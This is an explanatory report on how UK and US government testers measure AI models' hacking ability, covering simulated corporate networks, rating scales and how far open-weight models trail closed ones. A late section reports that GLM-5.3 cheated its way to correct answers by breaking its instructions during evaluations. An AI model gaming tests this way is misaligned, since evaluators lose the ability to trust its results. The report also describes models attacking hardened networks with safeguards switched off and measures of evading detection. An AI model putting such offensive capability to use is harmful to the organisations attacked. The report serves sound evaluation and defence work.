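AISI was most struck by how the two Astra models got in. They formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned on different systems. They also built their own tools and repaired existing ones. Some of this work drew on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen models do this kind of original research in its earlier ranges.

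That doesn't prove that earlier models lacked the ability. The Last Ones had a planted route, so a model could finish it with known techniques and didn't need new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is better evidence of a change, because Sol faced the same network as the others. AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. If Sol made 12 attempts, as the others did, its true success rate under the test conditions could still have been as high as 26%.

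### How far was this from a real network?

An error in the set-up of AISI's simulated network let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login details. In effect, they started as intruders who already had a foothold in the network, so the test shows little about whether they could have gained one from outside.

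This weakens the claim that the models broke into a hardened network, but it has little effect on the comparison with The Last Ones, because that range also begins after the attacker has gained access. The Astra models still had to get past Zero Energy's internal defences, which were much stronger. AISI plans to test breaking in and attacking from inside separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

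A larger gap is that no people or AI systems were watching for alerts and responding to them, though Zero Energy had automated protection. In a real company, a security team that noticed an intruder could disconnect a machine, cancel stolen passwords or close off part of the network. AISI says its results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network.

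Tests by the security company Irregular give some reason to think that detection would be a problem for the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on tasks that test evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, but scored higher than Sol on attacking networks and finding software flaws. If evasion hasn't improved along with other skills, results from a network without defenders will overstate what the model could do against a good security team. But Irregular used its own tasks, so the scores don't show how often GPT-6 Astra would have escaped notice in Zero Energy.

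Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although it solved Zero Energy 11 times. The most likely explanation is that the two testers mean different things by "hardened". Besides having the accidental foothold, Zero Energy ran without a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because the feature worked badly inside the simulation. Its machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI says the network follows many good defensive practices, which is a lower standard than having every known protection.

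Other differences make the result harder to interpret. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on to manage accounts and log people in. It also has no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that tend to build up in large organisations. A real network would be harder for a model to search, but it would also have more weaknesses to exploit, including people who can be tricked into giving away a password.

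The models had no internet access during the tests, so they couldn't look up information or download tools. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Thesis9 quotes the institute calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for these reasons.

AISI's results show the minimum the models could do in its test. The models solved Zero Energy, and different tools or more tokens could only have added to what AISI saw them do. The results don't establish a minimum for real networks, where defenders might stop an attack that succeeds every time in the simulation.

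The safeguards were switched off, so the results are more relevant to someone who gets past the safeguards or has a model without them. They don't describe what an ordinary customer could do with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Research outside AISI suggests that undefended ranges in general have become too easy. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that an AI attacker took over two other simulated networks when no defender opposed it. One imitated a technology company with about 20 machines, and its weaknesses included default and reused passwords. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its own tests. Until it publishes results from them, its ranges can't show how much a competent defender would reduce a model's chances of success.

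### Milestones without a growth rate

Mythos Preview finished a weakly defended network in April, a newer checkpoint finished an industrial one by May, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished a hardened one in November. The results on these three ranges show clear progress, but they don't yield a doubling time like the one AISI calculates from its narrow tasks.

AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones, but Thesis9 reports that it can't put a precise number on the difference. Solving The Last Ones and later Zero Energy would show that models had improved, but AISI couldn't calculate the rate of improvement without knowing how far apart the ranges are in difficulty.

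Knowing the human time for The Last Ones doesn't solve the problem. If we treat the range as a single 20-hour task and assume success falls at the same rate as in the earlier example (k = 1), Mythos Preview's six solves in ten would give a 50% time horizon of 30 hours. But that result is consistent with success rates from 26% to 88%, which would put the horizon anywhere from about seven hours to more than 140. A different value of k would also change the estimate. AISI left both of its early ranges out of its time-horizon estimates because two were too few.

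AISI can also compare many models on the same range by counting the steps they complete. On The Last Ones, the average rose from 16 steps for Opus 4.6 to 22 for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. But if the later steps are harder than the earlier ones, the same six-step gain can reflect different amounts of improvement depending on where it starts. Step counts on this range also can't exceed 32, just as success rates can't exceed 100%.

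The Zero Energy range allows one direct comparison over time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, while the two later Astra models solved the range in every completed run. Because all three faced the same network, this is the strongest evidence from any of the ranges that hacking ability rose quickly in the second half of 2026. The size of the rise is unclear, since the same counts could result from a large improvement or from a small one that got the models past a single obstacle that had stopped every earlier attempt.

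The median time fell by 64% and the median cost by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. But both figures partly reflect things other than hacking skill. A model finishes sooner if OpenAI runs it on faster computers, and a run costs less if OpenAI lowers its prices.

The ranges also don't allow a comparison between companies. AISI's published tests of Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other developers' models. If the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint could already have solved Zero Energy in May, then the best models of spring 2026 were closer in ability to those of November than the sequence of announcements suggests. Testing that checkpoint on Zero Energy would help show how much of the advance came after April.

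AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", in a post that Constantin quotes. AISI also says it has repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. The institute knows these tests better than anyone else, so its surprise deserves some weight. But the surprise also shows that AISI finds it hard to predict how difficult a range will be for a model, which is another reason not to infer a growth rate from the dates on which models solved the ranges.

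### What the National Cyber Security Centre made of it

The NCSC published its response on the same day as AISI's results. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The NCSC warned that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date.

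KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for basic protection, or the more detailed Cyber Assessment Framework. However, the NCSC doesn't regard Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

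That judgement goes beyond what AISI tested, but it is reasonable. If a model that starts with a foothold inside a network can take over one that follows many good practices, a company with weaker internal defences should be an easier target from the same position. The judgement is less well supported for attacks that begin from outside, because the set-up error kept Zero Energy from properly testing them.

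The NCSC also expects that defenders could detect such attacks. AISI's results don't show whether this is right, because nobody was watching the simulated network. Much would depend on how quickly a company reacts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a team that monitors its network around the clock some time to intervene. But an attack as fast as the best run could start and finish overnight, before a company that checks its alerts each morning noticed it.

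For now, the real attacks the NCSC sees are less inventive than those in Zero Energy. A week before AISI's announcement, the centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC expects open-weight models to become comparable in ability to the Astra models during 2027, which would make that ability available to people who can't get access to a closed-weight model without safeguards.

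The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, install security updates on the rest within hours instead of days, and replace old systems that they can no longer update or monitor. It also recommends stronger login methods, tested backups and practice in responding to an attack. The NCSC acknowledges that these measures are familiar. They would help against both the simpler attacks already under way and a model that can do its own research.

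## What trend does the US centre report, and how does it compare models?

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a chart in which the hacking ability of leading American models rises along a straight line from December 2024 onwards. CAISI used the chart to compare a Chinese model with American ones. It has not published the line's slope or a doubling time, so there is no figure to compare with AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

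The method behind CAISI's chart is useful even without a slope because it places CAISI's tasks on a common scale of difficulty. CAISI estimates each task's difficulty from the models' results. AISI had no such scale for its ranges.

### From test results to a rating

CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. An examiner who knows which questions each student answered correctly can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions.

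It starts with a grid of results that has a row for each model and a column for each task. It then assumes that every model has one level of ability, θ, and every task has one level of difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between the two:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

The function σ converts the gap between a model's ability, θ, and a task's difficulty, δ, into a probability between 0 and 1 that the model solves the task. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The last step is to find the values of θ and δ that best match the whole grid. A model's ability rises with the number of tasks it solves, adjusted for their difficulty. A task's difficulty depends on how many models failed it and how able those models were.

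CAISI stretches the results onto a more readable scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

Chess ratings use the same convention, with an opponent in place of the task. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task about 91% of the time. The same 400 points raise the success rate much less on a task that the first model already solves almost every time.

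| First model's chance | Chance for a model 200 points higher | Chance for a model 400 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a rating of 1260 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a rating of 999. The 261-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 4.5 times those of Opus 4.6, so GPT-5.5 should solve 82% of the tasks that Opus 4.6 has an even chance of solving. These ratings combine hacking with software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI fits a separate scale for hacking alone, but shows those ratings only on its chart.

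The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. If CAISI added 500 points to every ability and every difficulty, all the predicted chances would stay the same. A model rated 1200 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 600, and a doubling time for ratings would be meaningless. However, a gain of about 120 points doubles the odds of success.

### Joining old tests to new ones

The method's main advantage is that it can compare models that haven't taken the same test. Suppose an old model solves half the tasks on an old test and a middle model solves 91% of them. The middle model also takes a new, harder test and solves half of it, while the newest model solves 76%. If the tasks within each test are equally hard, the middle model is 400 points above the old one and the newest is 200 points above the middle one. The newest model is therefore 600 points above the old one, although they attempted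 none of the same tasks.

Testers need a method like this because hacking tests quickly become too easy. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". If testers just switch to a harder test, they can't compare the new results with earlier ones.

CAISI's hacking scale combines four sets of tasks. The two older sets are Cybench, the 40 competition puzzles that the US institute gave to o1 in 2024, and CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued flaws in real software. The two newer sets are ExploitBench and CTF-Archive.

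The method can also rate a model tested on only some of the tasks or benchmarks. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive from a subset of the tasks. It rated another Chinese model, Kimi K3, using ExploitBench alone, so it gave that rating a wider margin of error.

The results of the o1 test show why CAISI works from individual tasks instead of average scores. Averaged over single attempts, o1 solved 34.5% of Cybench, only slightly more than the best earlier model's 29.8%. US AISI and UK AISI also published the results for each task. On one cryptography puzzle, "Permuted", o1 succeeded in all ten attempts and the four earlier models never succeeded. On CAISI's scale, even raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes more than 750 points. Most of the other puzzles were so easy or so hard for all five models that the scores on them differed little, which made the difference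 in the average smaller.

The comparison between old and new tests depends on the accuracy of the results that connect them. CAISI (2025), an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, reports that GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench, more than double o1's average the year before. But NIST found that GPT-5 had taken some Cybench flags from online walkthroughs. If such successes stay in the grid, they make GPT-5 look more capable, and the old puzzles easier, than they really are. This error can move the older models up or down relative to the newer ones, which changes the slope of the trend.

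### What the two newer benchmarks measure

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. The model doesn't have to discover the flaw, so the test reveals little about the ability to find zero-days, flaws that nobody has yet reported. The task is similar to what attackers do when they study a newly published patch and then attack people who haven't installed it.

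Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, describes the scoring as a ladder. A model must first make V8 run the flawed code, then make it crash. Higher up, it must read or change memory that should be off limits. The top step is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any program the attacker chooses. V8's usual protections stay on throughout. Each flaw has 16 flags, and CAISI reports the percentage of flags a model captures across all 41 flaws.

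CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges that CAISI selected from a platform that Arizona State University developed. Each challenge counts as solved or unsolved, with no partial credit. The set covers far more separate problems than ExploitBench, but they are puzzles designed to be solvable, whereas the V8 flaws in ExploitBench are real mistakes in a browser that billions of people use.

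### How the American models scored

CAISI's July 2026 assessment includes scores for three American closed-weight models. Their developers' system-level safeguards were off, but the models could still refuse requests because of their training.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |

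The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by 14 challenges out of 285. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur in roughly one comparison in five, so this result doesn't establish which is better at these challenges.

Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is much clearer. It captured an average of about nine of the 16 flags per flaw, and GPT-5.5 captured between six and seven. The standard errors of 1.1 percentage points are probably too small. CAISI doesn't explain how it calculated them, but they match what one would get by treating every flag in three separate runs as an independent result. The flags aren't independent, because a model that can't crash V8 can't take it over either. But the gap of 16.5 percentage points would still be convincing if the true errors were three times as large.

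AISI had found the same two models very close together on its expert-level narrow tasks, and its ten attempts with each on The Last Ones were too few to separate them. CTF-Archive, which consists of the same kind of puzzle as the narrow tasks, gives nearly the same result. The two governments' results are therefore compatible, but CAISI also found that Mythos Preview was considerably better at building attacks on a browser, a difference that AISI's narrow tasks don't show. How far that advantage extends to other software is uncertain, since all 41 flaws are in one program.

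Later that month, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and compared it with the strongest American models. Those American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which summarises a newspaper report. That is 19 percentage points above Mythos Preview's score in the earlier assessment. The American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

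The two weeks separate the assessments, not the models' releases, so the 19-point difference doesn't represent two weeks of progress. Some test conditions may also have changed. GLM-5.2, which appears in both assessments, scored 21.4% in the first and 24% in the second. That change is too small to explain the whole difference, so the later comparison probably includes better models or better versions of them.

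The joint assessment also updates the results on The Last Ones, where the strongest American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview in April. By the time of the assessment, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished the range, and the most reliable of them did so in seven of ten attempts.

### Is hacking one ability?

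CAISI's formula gives each model a single θ for hacking, which doesn't fit the results very well. If a single θ were accurate, a model with a higher θ would have a better chance on every task, whether it involved a browser flaw or a cryptography puzzle. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are almost level on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 is 22 percentage points ahead on the CTF-Archive puzzles, a gap far too large to be luck.

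An earlier pair of models from the same two companies shows a similar pattern. In the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, CAISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.6% and Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7% on CVE-Bench, which uses real software flaws. On the Cybench puzzles, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and Opus 4 scored 46.9%. Some of the Cybench gap may come from the walkthroughs GPT-5 found, but the repeated pattern suggests that solving competition puzzles and exploiting real software are partly separate skills, and that OpenAI's models have been relatively stronger at the puzzles.

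If so, a model's rating depends on how much weight each kind of task receives. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, for example, lead on different benchmarks. If the two newer benchmarks count equally, Mythos Preview averages 61.4% and GPT-5.5 averages 55.6%. If every task counts equally, the 285 puzzles outweigh the 41 browser flaws, and GPT-5.5 leads by 66.8% to 64.5%. CAISI's formula always ranks two models that have taken the same tasks by their total scores, so the weights alone can decide which of these two has the higher θ.

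CAISI weighted all benchmarks within a subject equally when it calculated the combined ratings in its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation. That is a sensible default, since the number of tasks in a benchmark is largely arbitrary. The appendix to the July assessment doesn't state the weights for the hacking chart.

The formula also assumes that a task is equally difficult for every model. A puzzle that depends on one obscure fact may be easy for a model whose training data included it and nearly impossible for a stronger model whose training data didn't. Across hundreds of tasks, these differences should mostly cancel out, but they matter more if a whole category of tasks suits one generation of models. For example, all three Cybench puzzles that only o1 solved in 2024 were cryptography puzzles. A scale that gives each model a single ability score would count an improvement in cryptography as an improvement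 in hacking generally.

More complex versions of item response theory can score each model on several abilities, or let some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than other tasks do. CAISI chose the version with one number per model and one per task because it is simple and predicts results well. This version is good enough to show that the models of 2026 are far ahead of those of 2024, since the newer models are better at both puzzles and real flaws. It is less suited to ranking two models released within weeks of each other.

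### The line through the best models

CAISI bases its trend only on frontier models, which it defines as those with a higher rating than every earlier model from the same country. It plots each frontier model's rating against its release date, then fits a straight line by least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points.

Each model has to beat all the previous ones to qualify, so the line must slope upward and only its steepness is informative. A straight line on this scale means that the odds of solving a given task multiply by the same factor each year, so it describes exponential growth, as AISI's curve does.

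The trend line starts with o1, which CAISI treats as the point when frontier models began to support reasoning. AISI's 4.7-month estimate starts at the same point, so agreement between the two trends would not show whether the pace changed when reasoning models arrived.

CAISI draws a shaded band around the trend line to show which other straight lines are consistent with the data. It rejects, at the 95% confidence level, any line that leaves the band at any point. However, CAISI assumes that the trend is straight. If progress sped up in the spring of 2026, as AISI's results suggest, a single line from 2024 would average the slower and faster periods together.

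CAISI doesn't state a slope for the updated chart in the Kimi K3 assessment, and it didn't for the original. It uses these charts mainly to find which American model a Chinese model most resembles, which doesn't require a growth rate.

A slope would nonetheless allow a comparison with AISI, because the two methods are closely related. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, calculated time horizons for hacking using item response theory, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. AISI's horizons use the same idea. In the earlier formula for the odds, (h ÷ t)^k, the task's length t corresponds to CAISI's δ and the model's horizon h to θ.

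If k is 1, doubling a model's horizon doubles its odds on every task, which adds 120 points. On a chart like CAISI's, a doubling time of 4.7 months would then be a rise of about 310 points a year, and a doubling time of eight months would be about 180. These equivalents are rough, since k may not be 1 and the two governments use different tasks. But a rise of 500 points a year on CAISI's chart, for example, would be hard to reconcile with AISI's older estimate.

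CAISI doesn't need to know how long a task takes a person, so it avoids AISI's problems with human timings. But a CAISI rating, such as 1260, only has meaning when compared with other ratings, whereas an employer or a minister can get some idea of the work involved from a horizon of 16 minutes.

### Published results since August

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). NIST's list of the centre's publications includes no later model assessment and nothing on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that solved Zero Energy.

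Results for those models would be a good test of the straight line. If both models' ratings were close to an extension of the line, it would seem more likely that Zero Energy surprised AISI because it had misjudged how hard the range was. Ratings well above the line would support AISI's view that progress has accelerated since April.

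## How far behind are open-weight models?

Closed-weight models have consistently done best in AISI's hacking tests, and open-weight models have reached similar results some months later. The delay matters because a developer can't recall an open-weight model. Anyone who has downloaded it can remove its refusals and run it on private computers where nobody monitors its use. AISI therefore treats the delay as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed-weight models can find and fix weaknesses before similar ability becomes available without safeguards.

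### Turning scores into months

To calculate a lag, a tester gives an open-weight model the same tasks as a series of older closed-weight models, finds the closed model with the most similar results, and subtracts the release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On AISI's narrow tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, gives the difference as 4.3 months.

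An open-weight model often falls between two closed ones, so its estimated lag depends on which one the tester compares it with. Clark places DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the narrow tasks. V4 Pro dates from April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Opus 4.5. AISI used Opus 4.5 for the comparison and reported a lag of five months.

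The lag also grows each day until someone releases a stronger open-weight model, and then it drops. GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind when it came out. A month later there was still no better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 5.3 months. AISI measures the lag on release days, when it is shortest.

### AISI's estimate

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind. It had earlier estimated a lag of six to ten months, based on its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

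AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at all four levels of difficulty, including the hardest. AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed-weight ones.

The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when new. V4 Pro's lag on this network must therefore be more than seven months, so AISI's headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

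AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long attack.

The evidence that the lag has narrowed is suggestive but not strong. AISI hasn't published the 2025 tests behind the older estimate, and the ranges of the two estimates overlap between six and seven months. But AISI didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, so its tests may slightly underestimate them.

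### What a cheaper model can buy

At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. Actual costs may differ because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

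An attacker with $85 could buy one run with Opus 4.5 or about 70 with V4 Pro. If each V4 Pro run had an independent 2% chance of success on some target, the chance of at least one success in 70 runs would be about 76%. The extra runs would not help if V4 Pro got stuck at the same step every time.

*AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Albert Ziegler, head of AI at the security company XBOW, who says that half a year earlier an open-weight model would "just get lost" on a long task. He says cheaper models can now overtake the best ones if they have more time. Ziegler thinks these models are becoming good enough to be worth their price, more than they are catching up. If he is right, open-weight models could become much more useful to attackers even if they remain as far behind the best models as they are now.

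### Why CAISI's figure for DeepSeek is longer

CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 the same month as AISI and also found its hacking ability closest to that of Opus 4.6. This is useful confirmation because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and used different tasks from AISI's. The match is only approximate, since GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the CTF-Archive puzzles and Opus 4.6 had solved 46% in CAISI's spring tests. A gap of that size could be due to chance.

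CAISI and AISI disagree about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro is behind the frontier. In its evaluation of 1 May 2026, CAISI put the gap at about eight months, with the model at roughly the level of GPT-5. AISI put it at five months for the narrow tasks.

Much of the difference probably arises because CAISI's eight-month figure gives equal weight to five subjects, and hacking is only one of them. V4 Pro scored 46% on a test of abstract reasoning, where Opus 4.6 scored 63% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. It was also well behind both at rewriting programs in another programming language. These results lower V4 Pro's overall rating but are little evidence of how well it hacks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same effect. It was about four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall, where its closest match was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

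The hacking part of CAISI's evaluation was also thin, since it consisted only of an estimated score of 32% on CTF-Archive.

The two institutes also chose different reference models. CAISI named GPT-5 as the closest match to V4 Pro, and in Clark's account of AISI's results, GPT-5 ranks just below V4 Pro. The estimated gaps of five and eight months could therefore reflect nearly the same level of ability.

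CAISI's lag also compares countries rather than open-weight and closed models. NIST says President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models. The two comparisons usually coincide because the strongest open-weight models have recently been Chinese, but there have been exceptions. In NIST's 2025 results, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the Cybench puzzles, while the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40%, although Kimi did better on real software flaws.

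Testers outside government report similar lags. Lyptus Research put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind, according to a summary by Clark that 4o4-ai reposted. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports GLM-5.3's result on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. On Epoch's measures, open-weight models are therefore further behind in hacking than in general ability, whereas CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. Neither pattern seems reliable enough to use as a rule.

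| Open-weight model | Tester and tasks | Closest closed-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
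| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, hacking index | – | 6–7 months |

### Kimi K3 and the strongest American models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. They could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so they called the results preliminary.

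| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Browser flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests but far worse than the American models. The most important result is probably that Kimi K3 never reached the top step of the benchmark for any of the browser flaws, though it made some progress with them. The American models reached that step for about half of the flaws.

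The step counts also understate the gap on The Last Ones. TechInformed reports that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the 11 or 12 steps separating Kimi K3 from the American models are among the hardest.

Kimi K3 finished the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the most reliable closed-weight model had finished it in seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access. AISI had concluded the same about Claude Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

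The assessment doesn't give a lag in months. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models in the comparison are unnamed, so readers can't look up their release dates. AISI's earlier results allow a rough calculation. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is closest to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. Measured by the first complete attack instead, Kimi K3 was just over three months behind Mythos Preview. The shorter figure is less informative because it treats one success in ten as equal to three in ten.

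### After the weights came out

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). AISI had said it would then test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. Neither government appears to have published such a retest. Their joint assessment, updated on 12 August, still describes the evaluations as preliminary.

Irregular tested a copy of Kimi K3 that it hosted itself. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any part of CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that set, and closed-weight models first solved some of it in early 2026. By that measure, open-weight models were about half a year behind. Kimi K3 solved nothing on Irregular's hardest set, which requires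 new research on real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with staying on track through a long operation.

Anyone can in principle run a model like Kimi K3, but few people have the hardware. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most users would have to rent several powerful servers or go through a hosting company, which could at least watch for misuse.

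In September, CAISI called Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model for hacking, Fasano and colleagues report. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Lee (2026) provides outside evidence in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Kimi K3 had achieved nothing comparable on Chrome, though the browsers, budgets and test conditions differed.

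GLM-5.3 also carried out successful multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Testers therefore have to check how the model reached an answer before counting that answer as a success.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with June

The most recent government result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), which compares Moonshot's newer model with one that Anthropic released in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI tested both models on three of its newer simulated networks, all with stronger defences than The Last Ones.

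*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tests. The Doing Life network has antivirus software on every machine and cryptographic signatures on its traffic. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside, with no login details and only a deliberately vulnerable website to attack. Zero Energy is the hardened network that OpenAI's two Astra models had solved.

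| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10, average step 20 | 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI had no safeguards to get around. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot had said that it cut hacking data before it released the weights. AISI's results show that the version it tested through an online interface still had a good deal of hacking ability.

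Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July. The lag could be longer. Measuring to November, when people could first download the weights, would add a few weeks at most. If Mythos Preview, from April, can do as well on these networks as Mythos 5, the lag is about two months longer than AISI's figure.

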